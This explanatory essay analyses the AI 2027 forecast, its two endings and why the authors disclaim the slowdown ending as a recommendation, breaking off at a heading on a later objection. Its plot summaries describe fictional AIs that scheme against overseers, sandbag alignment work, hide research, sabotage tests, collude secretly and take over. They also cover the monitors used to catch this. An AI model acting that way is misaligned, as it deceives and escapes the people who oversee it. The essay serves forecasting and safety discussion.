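# Why the authors of AI 2027 say its slowdown ending is not a recommendation

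## The AI 2027 scenario and its two endings

*AI 2027* is a forecast of how artificial intelligence might develop, written as a story with dates. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published it in April 2025. The story starts in mid-2025 and splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee must decide whether America's leading AI company should press on with an AI system that its own researchers have come to distrust. In the race ending, the company continues at full speed and AI takes over. In the slowdown ending, it retreats to safer models and humans remain in control. The authors say in the text that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, though a reader could easily take it for one because it is the happier of the two.

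Four people wrote the content of AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, worked on governance at OpenAI until he left in 2024. His reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post in which he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step in text, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who specialised in AI chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander takes no credit for the forecast itself and lists some of Kokotajlo's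 wrong predictions from 2021, such as a wave of AI propaganda.

*AI 2027* took more than a year to produce. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalled writing a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wrote one period, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work.

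The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise, a four-hour game in which eight to fourteen people act out the arrival of very capable AI. The game opens in the scenario's April 2027, just after a US company has automated coding and China has stolen the model. The team starts there because it is the last moment that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Both of the scenario's endings come after that point. Games with this same opening have had quite different results. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others, and a few have ended in a world war.

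Lifland told AXRP that on the large questions, such as whether the AIs turn against their makers and how far the government steps in, the team wrote down what they thought most likely. The story also needed specific details, which are nearly always improbable individually. For example, he put the chance of AIs having the particular goals described in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

### The ideas the story depends on

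An AI is misaligned when it has goals other than those its developers tried to instil. In AI 2027, the developers write their intentions into a "Spec", a document of goals and rules, and train each model to follow it. They can't check whether the training worked, because they can't read a model's goals from its internals. Most of the training rewards success at hard tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but when no one can verify the answer, a claim that only looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one. The AI Futures Project therefore has its fictional models become misaligned gradually. Agent-2 is mostly aligned but sycophantic, Agent-3 tries to produce whatever looks good to its overseers, and Agent-4 schemes against them.

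Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In the story, it arrives through an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in capability that occurs as AIs do AI research and produce better AIs, which speed up the research further. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, as opposed to more computing power. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 by June and about 50 by September.

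These numbers overstate the acceleration of AI as a whole. AI 2027 estimates that about half of ordinary progress comes from adding computing power, which the AI researchers don't speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. A shortage of computing power for experiments also limits algorithmic progress. In September 2027 the fictional company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but the shortage holds the gain in algorithmic progress to a factor of 50, which is still about a year's worth every week.

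Lead time is how long a developer or a country can slow down before a rival catches up. At the branch point, the American company has a lead of two months, which is very little time to work out whether an AI is trustworthy. But at its September pace, the company would make more than eight years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, which is why the characters are so afraid of giving up the lead.

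### The story up to October 2027

The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. From late 2025, OpenBrain focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research. In mid-2026, China's government begins to pool the country's best researchers and much of its computing power around DeepCent, China's leading AI company, also fictional, which is then short of chips and about six months behind OpenBrain.

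In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. The thieves use an insider's credentials to get into the servers and copy the file out in small pieces in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do no serious damage. The theft reduces a comfortable American lead to a narrow one, so whenever someone later argues for caution, others reply that DeepCent is close behind.

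OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, codes better than any human. It also does much of its thinking in "neuralese", long lists of numbers passed around inside the model instead of written English. This lets the model carry far more information between steps of thought, but researchers can no longer follow its reasoning by reading it. AI 2027 acknowledges that real companies may never adopt the technique. It says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

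By August the White House treats the intelligence explosion as a matter of national security. Officials draft plans to seize rival companies' datacentres for OpenBrain and to bomb Chinese ones. Diplomats consider an arms control treaty. China has reason to want one because it is behind, but its overtures lead nowhere.

Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain puts it in charge of much of the company's daily work, including cybersecurity. Agent-3, which monitors it, then finds that when researchers inject random noise into copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as though the noise had disrupted an effort to do the tasks badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also flag thoughts of deception and AI takeover during work that gives it no reason to think about them. Each anomaly has an innocent explanation, and such probes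 are prone to false alarms. Together, though, the anomalies lead the alignment researchers to circulate a memo arguing that Agent-4 is working against the company.

The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House responds by creating the Oversight Committee, a group of company leaders and government officials that controls OpenBrain's AIs.

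The worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious risk of AI takeover. Their opponents say that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead, unless the government could sabotage DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The CEO proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

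### How each ending goes

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and Agent-4 builds successors that share its goals. Governments and companies increasingly defer to these AIs, and from 2028 robots build more robots. A US–China deal to end the race changes nothing because both countries' AIs are misaligned. In 2030, once the AIs can survive without people, they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. Lifland told AXRP that the bioweapon is only a mechanism the authors posited. They think the outcome is overdetermined once misaligned AIs run everything and everyone defers to them.

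In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 in favour of weaker models whose reasoning humans can read. The successors to these models turn out to be aligned, although OpenBrain has only a few months to make sure. The US and China then make another deal, in which only the Chinese AI is misaligned. Humans stay in control, but that control isn't democratic. Alexander wrote in his summary for Astral Codex Ten that if alignment succeeds, power falls by default to a few dozen technology executives and members of the US executive branch, an arrangement he called "technofeudalism".

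### What the authors meant by 2027

The year in the title is a most likely year, or mode, which is different from a median. The mode is the year with the highest probability, and the median is the date the forecaster thinks the technology is as likely to arrive before as after. The two can be far apart for a technology that might come soon but might also take decades. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a 15 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think the technology will probably arrive after 2030.

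Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when work on AI 2027 began, but had slipped to 2028 by publication, as Alexander explained at launch. The other authors' medians fell in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario" and added that moving all the dates would have been annoying. Many readers evidently missed this. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project explained in a front-page note that 2027 had been the modal year and that the medians were somewhat later.

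The team's forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median up to mid-2028. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the scenario. It found that the story's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but that the section on China's awakening in mid-2026 had not, as far as it could tell.

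The latest forecast has much shorter timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put his median for the superhuman researcher at the end of 2028, and Lifland's had been about 2030.

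The authors' biggest reason for this shift, among many, was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent even under Kokotajlo's version of their model. Such a surprising result is strong evidence if the measurement is sound, but METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the authors warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027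 and mid-2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks much of the change is people catching up with what the companies had been saying about themselves for months.

The November forecast is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. Lifland and colleagues hope somebody does, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, for which they refer readers to Plan A, the recommendation they had published in July.

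## How the slowdown ending came to be written and what its disclaimers say

The team wrote the race ending first. They weren't aiming for any particular outcome, but working forward one period at a time led them to an AI takeover. The AI Futures Project explains in the scenario's introduction that they then wrote a second branch because they also wanted to show "a more hopeful way things could end". That branch went through several versions.

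The slowdown ending starts from a fixed outcome, that humans remain in control, and follows what its authors considered the most likely path there from the October 2027 vote. This makes it a conditional forecast, a prediction of what would happen given a stated outcome, whereas the race ending is a plain forecast of what they thought would happen. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland call the slowdown ending the more difficult one, because they had to reach a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation".

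### Lifland's account of the two endings

Thomas Larsen joined the project in mid-2024, about six months after Lifland began the first draft, and the team then worked for another nine months. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo had the overall vision and contributed much of the high-level story, but all three worked on every part. Romeo Dean worked part-time, forecasting computing power and security. Near the end, Larsen did much of the drafting while Lifland turned to forecasting when the AIs would arrive and how fast they would improve.

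Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why a forecast should have two endings when its authors thought the race ending more likely. Lifland was answering more than a year after publication and had to think back to the main reasons. He said the team thought it valuable to assume success and describe what it would look like, because this would show which decisions separated the two outcomes. They also worried that with only one ending, readers would overestimate their confidence in it. Two endings would appeal to a wider range of people and make clear that the team considered both outcomes plausible.

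Lifland said the team tried for a while to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but never managed it. If alignment takes years, OpenBrain can't solve it within a two-month lead, so DeepCent has to stop as well, and stay stopped. He said the geopolitical assumptions this required were very hard to make, and the team had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic. He still thinks the attempt was worthwhile because of what they learned from failing.

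The short slowdown in the published ending therefore seems to reflect what the authors could believe governments would do in late 2027, not an estimate that a few months would be enough. The failure is also somewhat awkward for them, because they later recommended something close to a long, negotiated slowdown. If three people who wanted to describe one couldn't make it believable, that is some evidence that it would be hard to bring about. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because they were trying to start from October 2027, when most of the time for negotiating had gone.

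Filan then asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the slowdown ending, beyond the lucky choice to slow down. Lifland agreed. He said the authors have different probabilities for how such a slowdown would turn out, but they would all accept that the people in the story could not be very confident of success. The race with China was still on, and the intelligence explosion was still uncomfortably fast even with a little more time. He would have liked a more robust story.

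Some of the strange events in both endings come from the way the team handled probability. Lifland pointed out that a writer who always picks the most likely event will write a story in which too little happens. Suppose a drastic event has a 3 per cent chance of occurring in any given month. It probably won't occur in any particular month, so the writer always leaves it out. But over the 30 months between the scenario's publication and the vote, the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent, if the months are independent. The team tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more such events, although each one is easy for critics to attack. An event can therefore be in the story because the authors expected something of that general kind, whether or not they would recommend it.

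### The three disclaimers

AI 2027 gives its first disclaimer in the introduction, directly after mentioning the two endings. It says the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the goal is predictive accuracy. This disclaimer covers the whole scenario, including everything before the vote.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecaster might, for example, announce that a treaty is coming so that governments will sign one. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are emphatically not doing this, and that they hope what they depict "does not come to pass". Taken literally, that hope covers the slowdown ending too. They may have been thinking mainly of the race ending, but the literal reading also makes sense, since someone can prefer the slowdown ending to extinction and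 still hope for something much safer than either.

The second disclaimer, titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", is a box at the end of the October 2027 chapter, immediately before the reader chooses an ending. In it, the AI Futures Project describes the order in which it wrote the endings and adds that the second starts from the same point as the first, "including the misalignment and concentration of power issues". The authors say they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, but they do endorse some. For example, they think slowing down is better than racing.

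Alongside their denials, the authors say they agree with the six committee members who vote to slow down. They decline to recommend much of what people do before and after that vote, but they don't list the choices they reject, so a reader who wants their opinion of a particular step has to look in their other work. In the box, they promise to set out policy recommendations later that will be "quite different from what is depicted here", and they link to an op-ed as a preview.

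In the box, the authors say they wrote the ending around what they thought "would most likely instead lead to an outcome where humans remain in control". They must mean the most likely story in which humans happen to keep control, which fits Lifland's description of assuming success and asking what it would look like. On its own, the sentence could also mean the most reliable method of keeping humans in control, which a sensible person would recommend. The authors rule out that reading in the box's next sentence, where they call the ending "importantly different" from what they would recommend as a roadmap.

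The condition that "humans remain in control" is also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't specify which humans. By the end of the story, the authors are unsure whether the Oversight Committee will give up its power or keep it, so the ending meets the condition even if it leads to a permanent dictatorship.

The third disclaimer comes after the last scenes of the slowdown ending, under the heading "Reminder that this scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation". It repeats that the authors don't endorse many of the actions in either ending, and adds that the slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". This means that giving an AI the goals its developers intend is easier in the story than the authors expect it to be in reality.

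At least one outside reader thought this was too mild. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) appeared on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Larsen used to work, within a week of the scenario. Its author admired AI 2027 and was telling lots of people to read it, but considered the race ending the only realistic path in it and wrote that the slowdown ending had "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The scenario's authors agree that the slowdown ending is too optimistic, but disagree with this critic about how much.

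In the other addition, AI 2027 calls the ending a best guess about how humanity could "successfully muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings, pivots, intense technical work on alignment, and virtuous people winning power struggles. Few of these can be planned. A government can pay for technical work and prepare to change course, but it can't schedule a rude awakening that arrives in time and frightens the right people, or ensure in advance that the virtuous side wins. The authors say they don't think anyone should aim for this as a plan, and then remark on which companies seem to be aiming for something like it.

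The disclaimers raise separate objections to the slowdown ending, so answering one would not make the ending a recommendation. If alignment turned out to be easy, the technical assumptions would no longer be optimistic, but the authors could still object to a few executives and officials holding so much power. If everyone on the committee were completely trustworthy, the ending would still depend on solving a hard technical problem in a few months.

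The closing reminder also explains why the authors published a hopeful ending despite all this. They hoped to draw criticism from people more optimistic than themselves, and the ending was partly a challenge to those people to write a better one. They ask for a scenario of perhaps ten pages describing what success looks like, and had already offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

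### Where readers meet the disclaimers, and what has changed

The authors call boxes in the scenario "expandables", which suggests that the boxes stay closed until a reader clicks on them. If the second disclaimer works this way, a reader hurrying to the choice of ending would see only its title, and would miss both the statement that slowing down is better than racing and the promise of different recommendations. Only readers who finish the slowdown ending will see the third disclaimer.

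Some readers found the story on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a user named Manuel reposted it with Kokotajlo's permission. The repost opens with a short summary, Kokotajlo's introduction and the authors' biographies, but omits their statement that AI 2027 is not a recommendation. Kokotajlo does say in his introduction that he has copied only the first half of the story, and he urges people to read it on the website instead.

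The wording seems to have been stable. An early copy of the introduction has the same first disclaimer as the 2026 version, with the same footnote about self-fulfilling prophecies. The front-page note from November 2025 deals only with the date in the title. The AI Futures Project may have thought the existing disclaimers were already clear enough about the endings, or perhaps fewer people had complained about the endings than about the date.

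One part of the box is now out of date. On 26 July 2026 the AI Futures Project still promised there that recommendations would follow "in later work", but the authors had already published them. On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported their call for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

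### Why the likeliest route to success can be a poor plan

A story can be the most likely way for things to go well and still not be one to aim for. The following example shows how, using invented numbers that are not the authors' estimates.

Suppose 1,000 possible worlds all develop very powerful AI. People muddle through in 600 of them, the major powers sign a treaty to slow down in 50, and everyone races in 350.

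| What people do | Worlds | Worlds that end well | Chance of ending well | Share of all good endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddle through | 600 | 120 | 20% | 71% |
| Sign a treaty | 50 | 40 | 80% | 24% |
| Race | 350 | 10 | 3% | 6% |

Of the 170 worlds that end well, 120 do so by muddling through, so a forecaster describing the most likely good ending should describe that. But someone choosing what to do should compare the chances of ending well, and the treaty's chance is four times as high.

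The two columns answer different questions, and Bayes' rule connects them:

P(route | good ending) = P(good ending | route) × P(route) ÷ P(good ending)

This gives 0.20 × 0.60 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.71, for muddling through and 0.80 × 0.05 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.24, for the treaty. The conditional forecast includes P(route), which is how often people take the route. Muddling through accounts for most of the good endings because it is common, even though it fails four times out of five. The treaty would produce few good endings even if it always worked, because people rarely take that route.

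The forecast can therefore change without any plan becoming better or worse. If politics shifted and 100 of the racing worlds signed a treaty instead, there would be 150 treaty worlds. At the same 80 per cent success rate, 120 of them would end well, as many as among the worlds that muddle through. A forecaster would then have to say that success was equally likely to come by either route, although a world with a treaty was always more likely to end well.

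The authors had another reason to keep their advice separate from the ending, which starts from a bad position. The committee has to choose in October 2027, when its lead is nearly gone. A government reading the scenario in April 2025 had two and a half years to try to avoid ever facing such a choice, so the committee's best option is unlikely to be good advice for that government.

The example overstates the case for treaties in one respect. It compares worlds in which a treaty gets signed with worlds in which people muddle through, but people can only try to get a treaty signed. The worlds that succeed may also have other advantages, such as more trusting governments or clearer evidence of danger, and some of the 80 per cent may be due to those instead of to the treaty.

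Suppose that an attempt to get a treaty succeeds one time in five, and that a treaty gives an 80 per cent chance of a good ending. If a failed attempt leaves people muddling through as before, with a 20 per cent chance, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent, so trying is well worth it. If a failed attempt sets off a race, perhaps because each side used the talks to catch up, the overall chance falls to about 18 per cent, which is worse than not trying. A recommendation therefore needs an argument about what happens if the attempt fails. The disclaimers establish that the slowdown ending was never meant as a recommendation, but they leave that argument to the authors' other work.

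## The steps of the slowdown ending and where they depend on luck

The slowdown ending runs from October 2027 to 2030, but its first nine months determine most of the outcome. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, compared with December 2027 in the race ending, so slowing down delays it by only four months. In that time OpenBrain has to prove that its best AI is lying, replace it with one that isn't, and recover its lead over DeepCent, while nobody starts a war or seizes control of the AIs.

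The people in the story need luck with evidence, politics, technical alignment, and who ends up with power. The evidence of misalignment must be clear enough, and come early enough, to act on. AI 2027 doesn't group the steps this way, but the ingredients in its closing reminder, from rude awakenings to virtuous people winning power struggles, match these four kinds of luck fairly well.

### Exposing Agent-4

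The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down, under public pressure and out of fear of misalignment. This outcome depends on luck in the vote itself, which would have been tied if one member of the majority had changed sides, and on earlier luck with the evidence. The public pressure came from the leaked memo, which the researchers could write only because Agent-4's sabotage left traces that a weaker AI could detect.

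In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory that half a million copies had used to exchange thoughts, so the copies have to message each other in English. Weaker models read all the messages and pick out lies, which the alignment team uses to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise.

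The team then isolates versions of Agent-4 saved in earlier weeks and asks each one the same questions about its past research. Their answers contradict each other on details. The researchers work out from the contradictions that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of reading an AI's thoughts from its internals. It had hidden the solution so that it could make the next AI share its goals instead of OpenBrain's. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models such as Agent-3.

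This is where the story depends most on luck with evidence. When the committee votes, every anomaly still has an innocent explanation, but within weeks the researchers have something close to proof. If Agent-4 had kept its account consistent, or if humans had been unable to understand its discoveries, the committee would have had only the same ambiguous signs while its lead shrank, and the four members who wanted to race would have had a stronger case every week. It also helps that Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity, mostly sticks to its assigned tasks while people investigate it.

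### Safer-1 and the merger of the American companies

The enlarged team tries dozens of approaches to alignment and puts the most resources into "faithful chain of thought". The team makes the AI reason in written English and never trains its thoughts to look nice, so that people can read them to learn what the AI is thinking. The result is Safer-1. In a note to the story, the AI Futures Project says that OpenBrain builds it on Agent-2's pretraining and removes the neuralese.

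Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, and Safer-1 only 20-fold. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way as Agent-4. But its reasoning is readable, so it can't plot much without someone noticing, and OpenBrain can use it for research and study how its goals went wrong. The technical luck is that making the reasoning readable reduces the speedup by only a factor of 3.5. If Safer-1 had only tripled the pace of research, as Agent-2 had in January, OpenBrain would have found it much harder to stay cautious and keep up with DeepCent.

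Even so, DeepCent is catching up by November. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with DeepCent's 10 per cent. The rival chief executives distrust OpenBrain's safety record, but they agree in return for concessions, including a place in the project. It takes a lot of political luck for all of them to agree within a few weeks, since any of them might have gone to court.

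The merger saves the slowdown but makes the concentration of power worse. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and some of them fantasise about taking over the world. A small group could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to it and wait until the AIs were running everything. In another note, the AI Futures Project imagines how people might justify this to themselves. An executive might say he must act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal to himself, and the President might say nobody voted for the executive.

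Nobody acts on these fantasies of seizing power. Some of the people who could are decent, and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The committee then requires all its members to approve any change to the Spec and lets every member read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AIs. These rules make the outcome depend less on luck, though it is still lucky that these particular people hold power. The AIs' readable reasoning also helps, because it makes a secret loyalty harder to hide.

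### Failed talks and a return to racing

By December the American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable. China expects to fall behind because OpenBrain has five times as much computing power, so it wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss pausing AI development, merging the two projects, or creating an international inspectorate. The AIs think the countries could verify an agreement by fitting chips with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing, if each side helped design the devices and could inspect them. But neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that the devices would catch cheating. The talks fail, and the United States tightens its export controls.

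China doesn't go to war afterwards, which is lucky because it has reasons to beyond its fear of losing. The AI Futures Project estimates in its notes that American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow the Chinese project by about 25 per cent in December and 40 per cent by February. The Chinese government was already preparing to invade Taiwan and might well have treated the attacks as an act of war.

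In January 2028, OpenBrain produces Safer-2, its first aligned model in this branch. Hundreds of researchers have spent the past month training models in different ways, reading each model's reasoning to see how its goals differ from the Spec, and adjusting the training. They find a method that instils the right goals instead of just the appearance of them. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding. AI 2027 says that without them, the work would take hundreds of top human researchers many years.

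This step requires more technical luck than any before it. The researchers don't know in advance that a suitable method exists, and they find one in about a month. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. Everyone there thinks the method it picks will probably work, and it fails, so researchers' confidence in a method is no guide to whether it will work. Luck doesn't fully explain OpenBrain's success, because it gave up its lead to get a model whose reasoning people could check.

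Safer-3 follows in February and speeds up AI research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's model. When American leaders ask it for strategies, it says they could hold back and let China overtake them, race until they can crush China, or make a deal. It warns that racing could lead to nuclear war, but the President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". According to the AI Futures Project's notes, even Safer-3 isn't sure people will keep control of its successors, and it thinks more time would reduce the risk. So four months after the vote to slow down, the government is racing again and relying on China not to carry out its threats.

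### Safer-4 and the deal between the AIs

Safer-4, the first superintelligence in this branch, arrives in April 2028. Nearly half a million copies work on AI research at 40 times human speed, and the human researchers can't keep up. The evidence that Safer-4 is aligned looks sound, but AIs wrote most of it. The alignment team has one chance, because if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is too late. Some team members beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

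Safer-4 turns out to be aligned. The team couldn't have known this in April, because a misaligned Safer-4 would have looked the same to them. They had some reason for hope, since Safer-2 was aligned and could help people check Safer-3, which designed Safer-4. But an unnoticed mistake at any of these steps could have carried through to Safer-4.

In June, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2, China's newest model, is probably misaligned. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse to hand over the weights, but they run tests that Safer-4 has designed. The results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned, perhaps because DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal, admitting that it doesn't care about China and wants resources for its own projects. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space, DeepCent-2 will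 get the rest, and Safer-4 can do more or less as it likes on Earth.

To enforce the bargain, they plan a new AI called Consensus-1 and chips that can run nothing else. Both governments then sign a peace treaty and begin replacing their chips. The Chinese government thinks the treaty is the whole agreement, but Safer-4 has told the White House everything.

The AIs make a very similar deal in the race ending, where both are misaligned and humanity loses everything. The good result in July therefore depends mostly on the technical luck in April. But it also depends on DeepCent-2 wanting something that people can spare and preferring a small share of space to a fight it might lose. If it had cared about controlling Earth, even an aligned Safer-4 might have had no peaceful deal to offer.

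### The election, the coup and the committee

In the 2028 presidential election, the committee could use its AIs to keep its own side in office. In March it agrees to give both major parties the same access to Safer-3, because some members believe in fairness and others know that someone might tell the press if they cheated. By September the Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, is five points ahead thanks to the peace treaty. Enough of the committee still votes to keep the help roughly equal, and he wins easily in November.

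AI 2027 describes the election as "mostly fair", but this seems generous, because giving both candidates equal help with speeches doesn't make up for either of the Vice President's two advantages. In May the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 that is instructed to improve public sentiment around AI, when AI is the main issue and the Vice President is defending the administration's record on it. And when voters ask him who controls the AIs, he mentions a group of experts but gives no details.

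Pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030, and the government's own AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then democratic elections. The AIs in both countries had been planning this for years. Similar events occur elsewhere, and countries join a world government called the United Nations but obviously under American control. Whether this counts as good luck depends on who controls Safer-4's successors, since an AI that can overthrow one government without bloodshed could presumably do the same to others, including the American one.

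AI 2027 leaves the last step open. The committee can't hold all the hard power forever while letting democratic politics continue, so it must eventually give up its power or use the AIs to end democracy. Members who want to share power might alert Congress, and a divided committee couldn't turn the AIs against Congress. But some members are ambitious, and others may fear that a more open government would uncover their past crimes. AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible. It also says the committee would probably have fought over this in 2028, so the story doesn't show the struggle that matters most for human freedom.

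### What the authors endorse and what they doubt

AI 2027 explicitly endorses only the choice to slow down, and it doesn't specify which of its technical alignment assumptions are optimistic, so much of the last column below is inference.

| Step | Main kind of luck | The authors' view |
|---|---|---|
| Committee votes to slow down | Politics | Endorsed |
| Researchers expose Agent-4 | Evidence | Not stated |
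| Readable models lead to an aligned Safer-2 | Technical alignment | Doubted as too optimistic |
| OpenBrain absorbs its rivals' computing power | Politics | Not stated, probably opposed |
| Treaty talks fail but China stays out of war | Politics | Not stated, but they later argued for a treaty |
| President chooses "We win, they lose" | Politics | Not stated, almost certainly opposed |
| Safer-4 turns out to be aligned | Technical alignment | Doubted as too optimistic |
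| The two countries' AIs make a deal | Technical alignment | Not stated |
| Election stays mostly fair | Who wins power | Not stated |
| AIs help to overthrow China's government | Who wins power | Not stated |
| Committee keeps or gives up its power | Who wins power | Both outcomes plausible |

Some of these inferences are safer than others. Axios reported that in July 2026 the authors called for companies in several countries to develop AI slowly "instead of racing each other in secrecy". That seems to conflict with the President's choice in February and, less strongly, with putting half the world's computing power under one company. There is much less evidence of what the authors think about the way OpenBrain exposes Agent-4. Questioning isolated copies seems sensible, but the authors might object to keeping Agent-4 running in the meantime.

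AI 2027 could recommend some steps of the slowdown ending, such as building models with readable reasoning, and its remarks about faithful English suggest that it would. Other steps are outcomes that nobody can choose. Safer-2 turning out to be aligned is one of these, and AI 2027 can only estimate how likely that is.

### How the chances combine

The scenario gives no probability for the slowdown ending, and Lifland gave no figure when AXRP asked him about its luck.

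The slowdown ending can depend heavily on luck even if each step is likely to succeed. Suppose it needs five things to go right: researchers expose Agent-4, the committee votes to slow down, the alignment method works, China stays out of war, and nobody seizes the AIs. If each has a 70 per cent chance (a figure invented for illustration), and success at one doesn't change the odds of another, the chance that all five go right is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

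The real steps aren't independent, so the chance of each one has to take account of what has already happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Steps can succeed together because they have a common cause. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds, alignment is easy, governments are competent, and each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance of success. In the other half, each step has a 50 per cent chance. The average for each step is still 70 per cent, but all five succeed 59 per cent of the time in the favourable worlds and 3 per cent of the time in the others, or about 31 per cent overall. That is nearly double the 17 per cent chance if the steps were independent.

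Success at one step can also make a later one harder. OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and the President responds by merging the companies, which leaves fewer people in charge of more powerful AIs. If this cut the chance of avoiding a power grab from 70 to 40 per cent, and the other four steps each kept an independent 70 per cent chance, the chance of all five succeeding would fall from 17 to about 10 per cent.

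In the story, the technical steps are closely linked. If OpenBrain's method works on Safer-2, it is more likely to work on Safer-4, and most of the deal with DeepCent-2 follows from that. Treating these steps as independent would make the ending look less likely than it is. The steps about power are different, because a working alignment method doesn't make the people who control the AI more honest. It may even make a coup more tempting, since an aligned AI would reliably carry out the plotters' orders.

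Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives only the chance of this particular story. The chance that humans stay in control must be higher, because things could go well in other ways. For example, if the committee had voted to race in October, another leak in November might have changed its mind.

### Max Harms's objection

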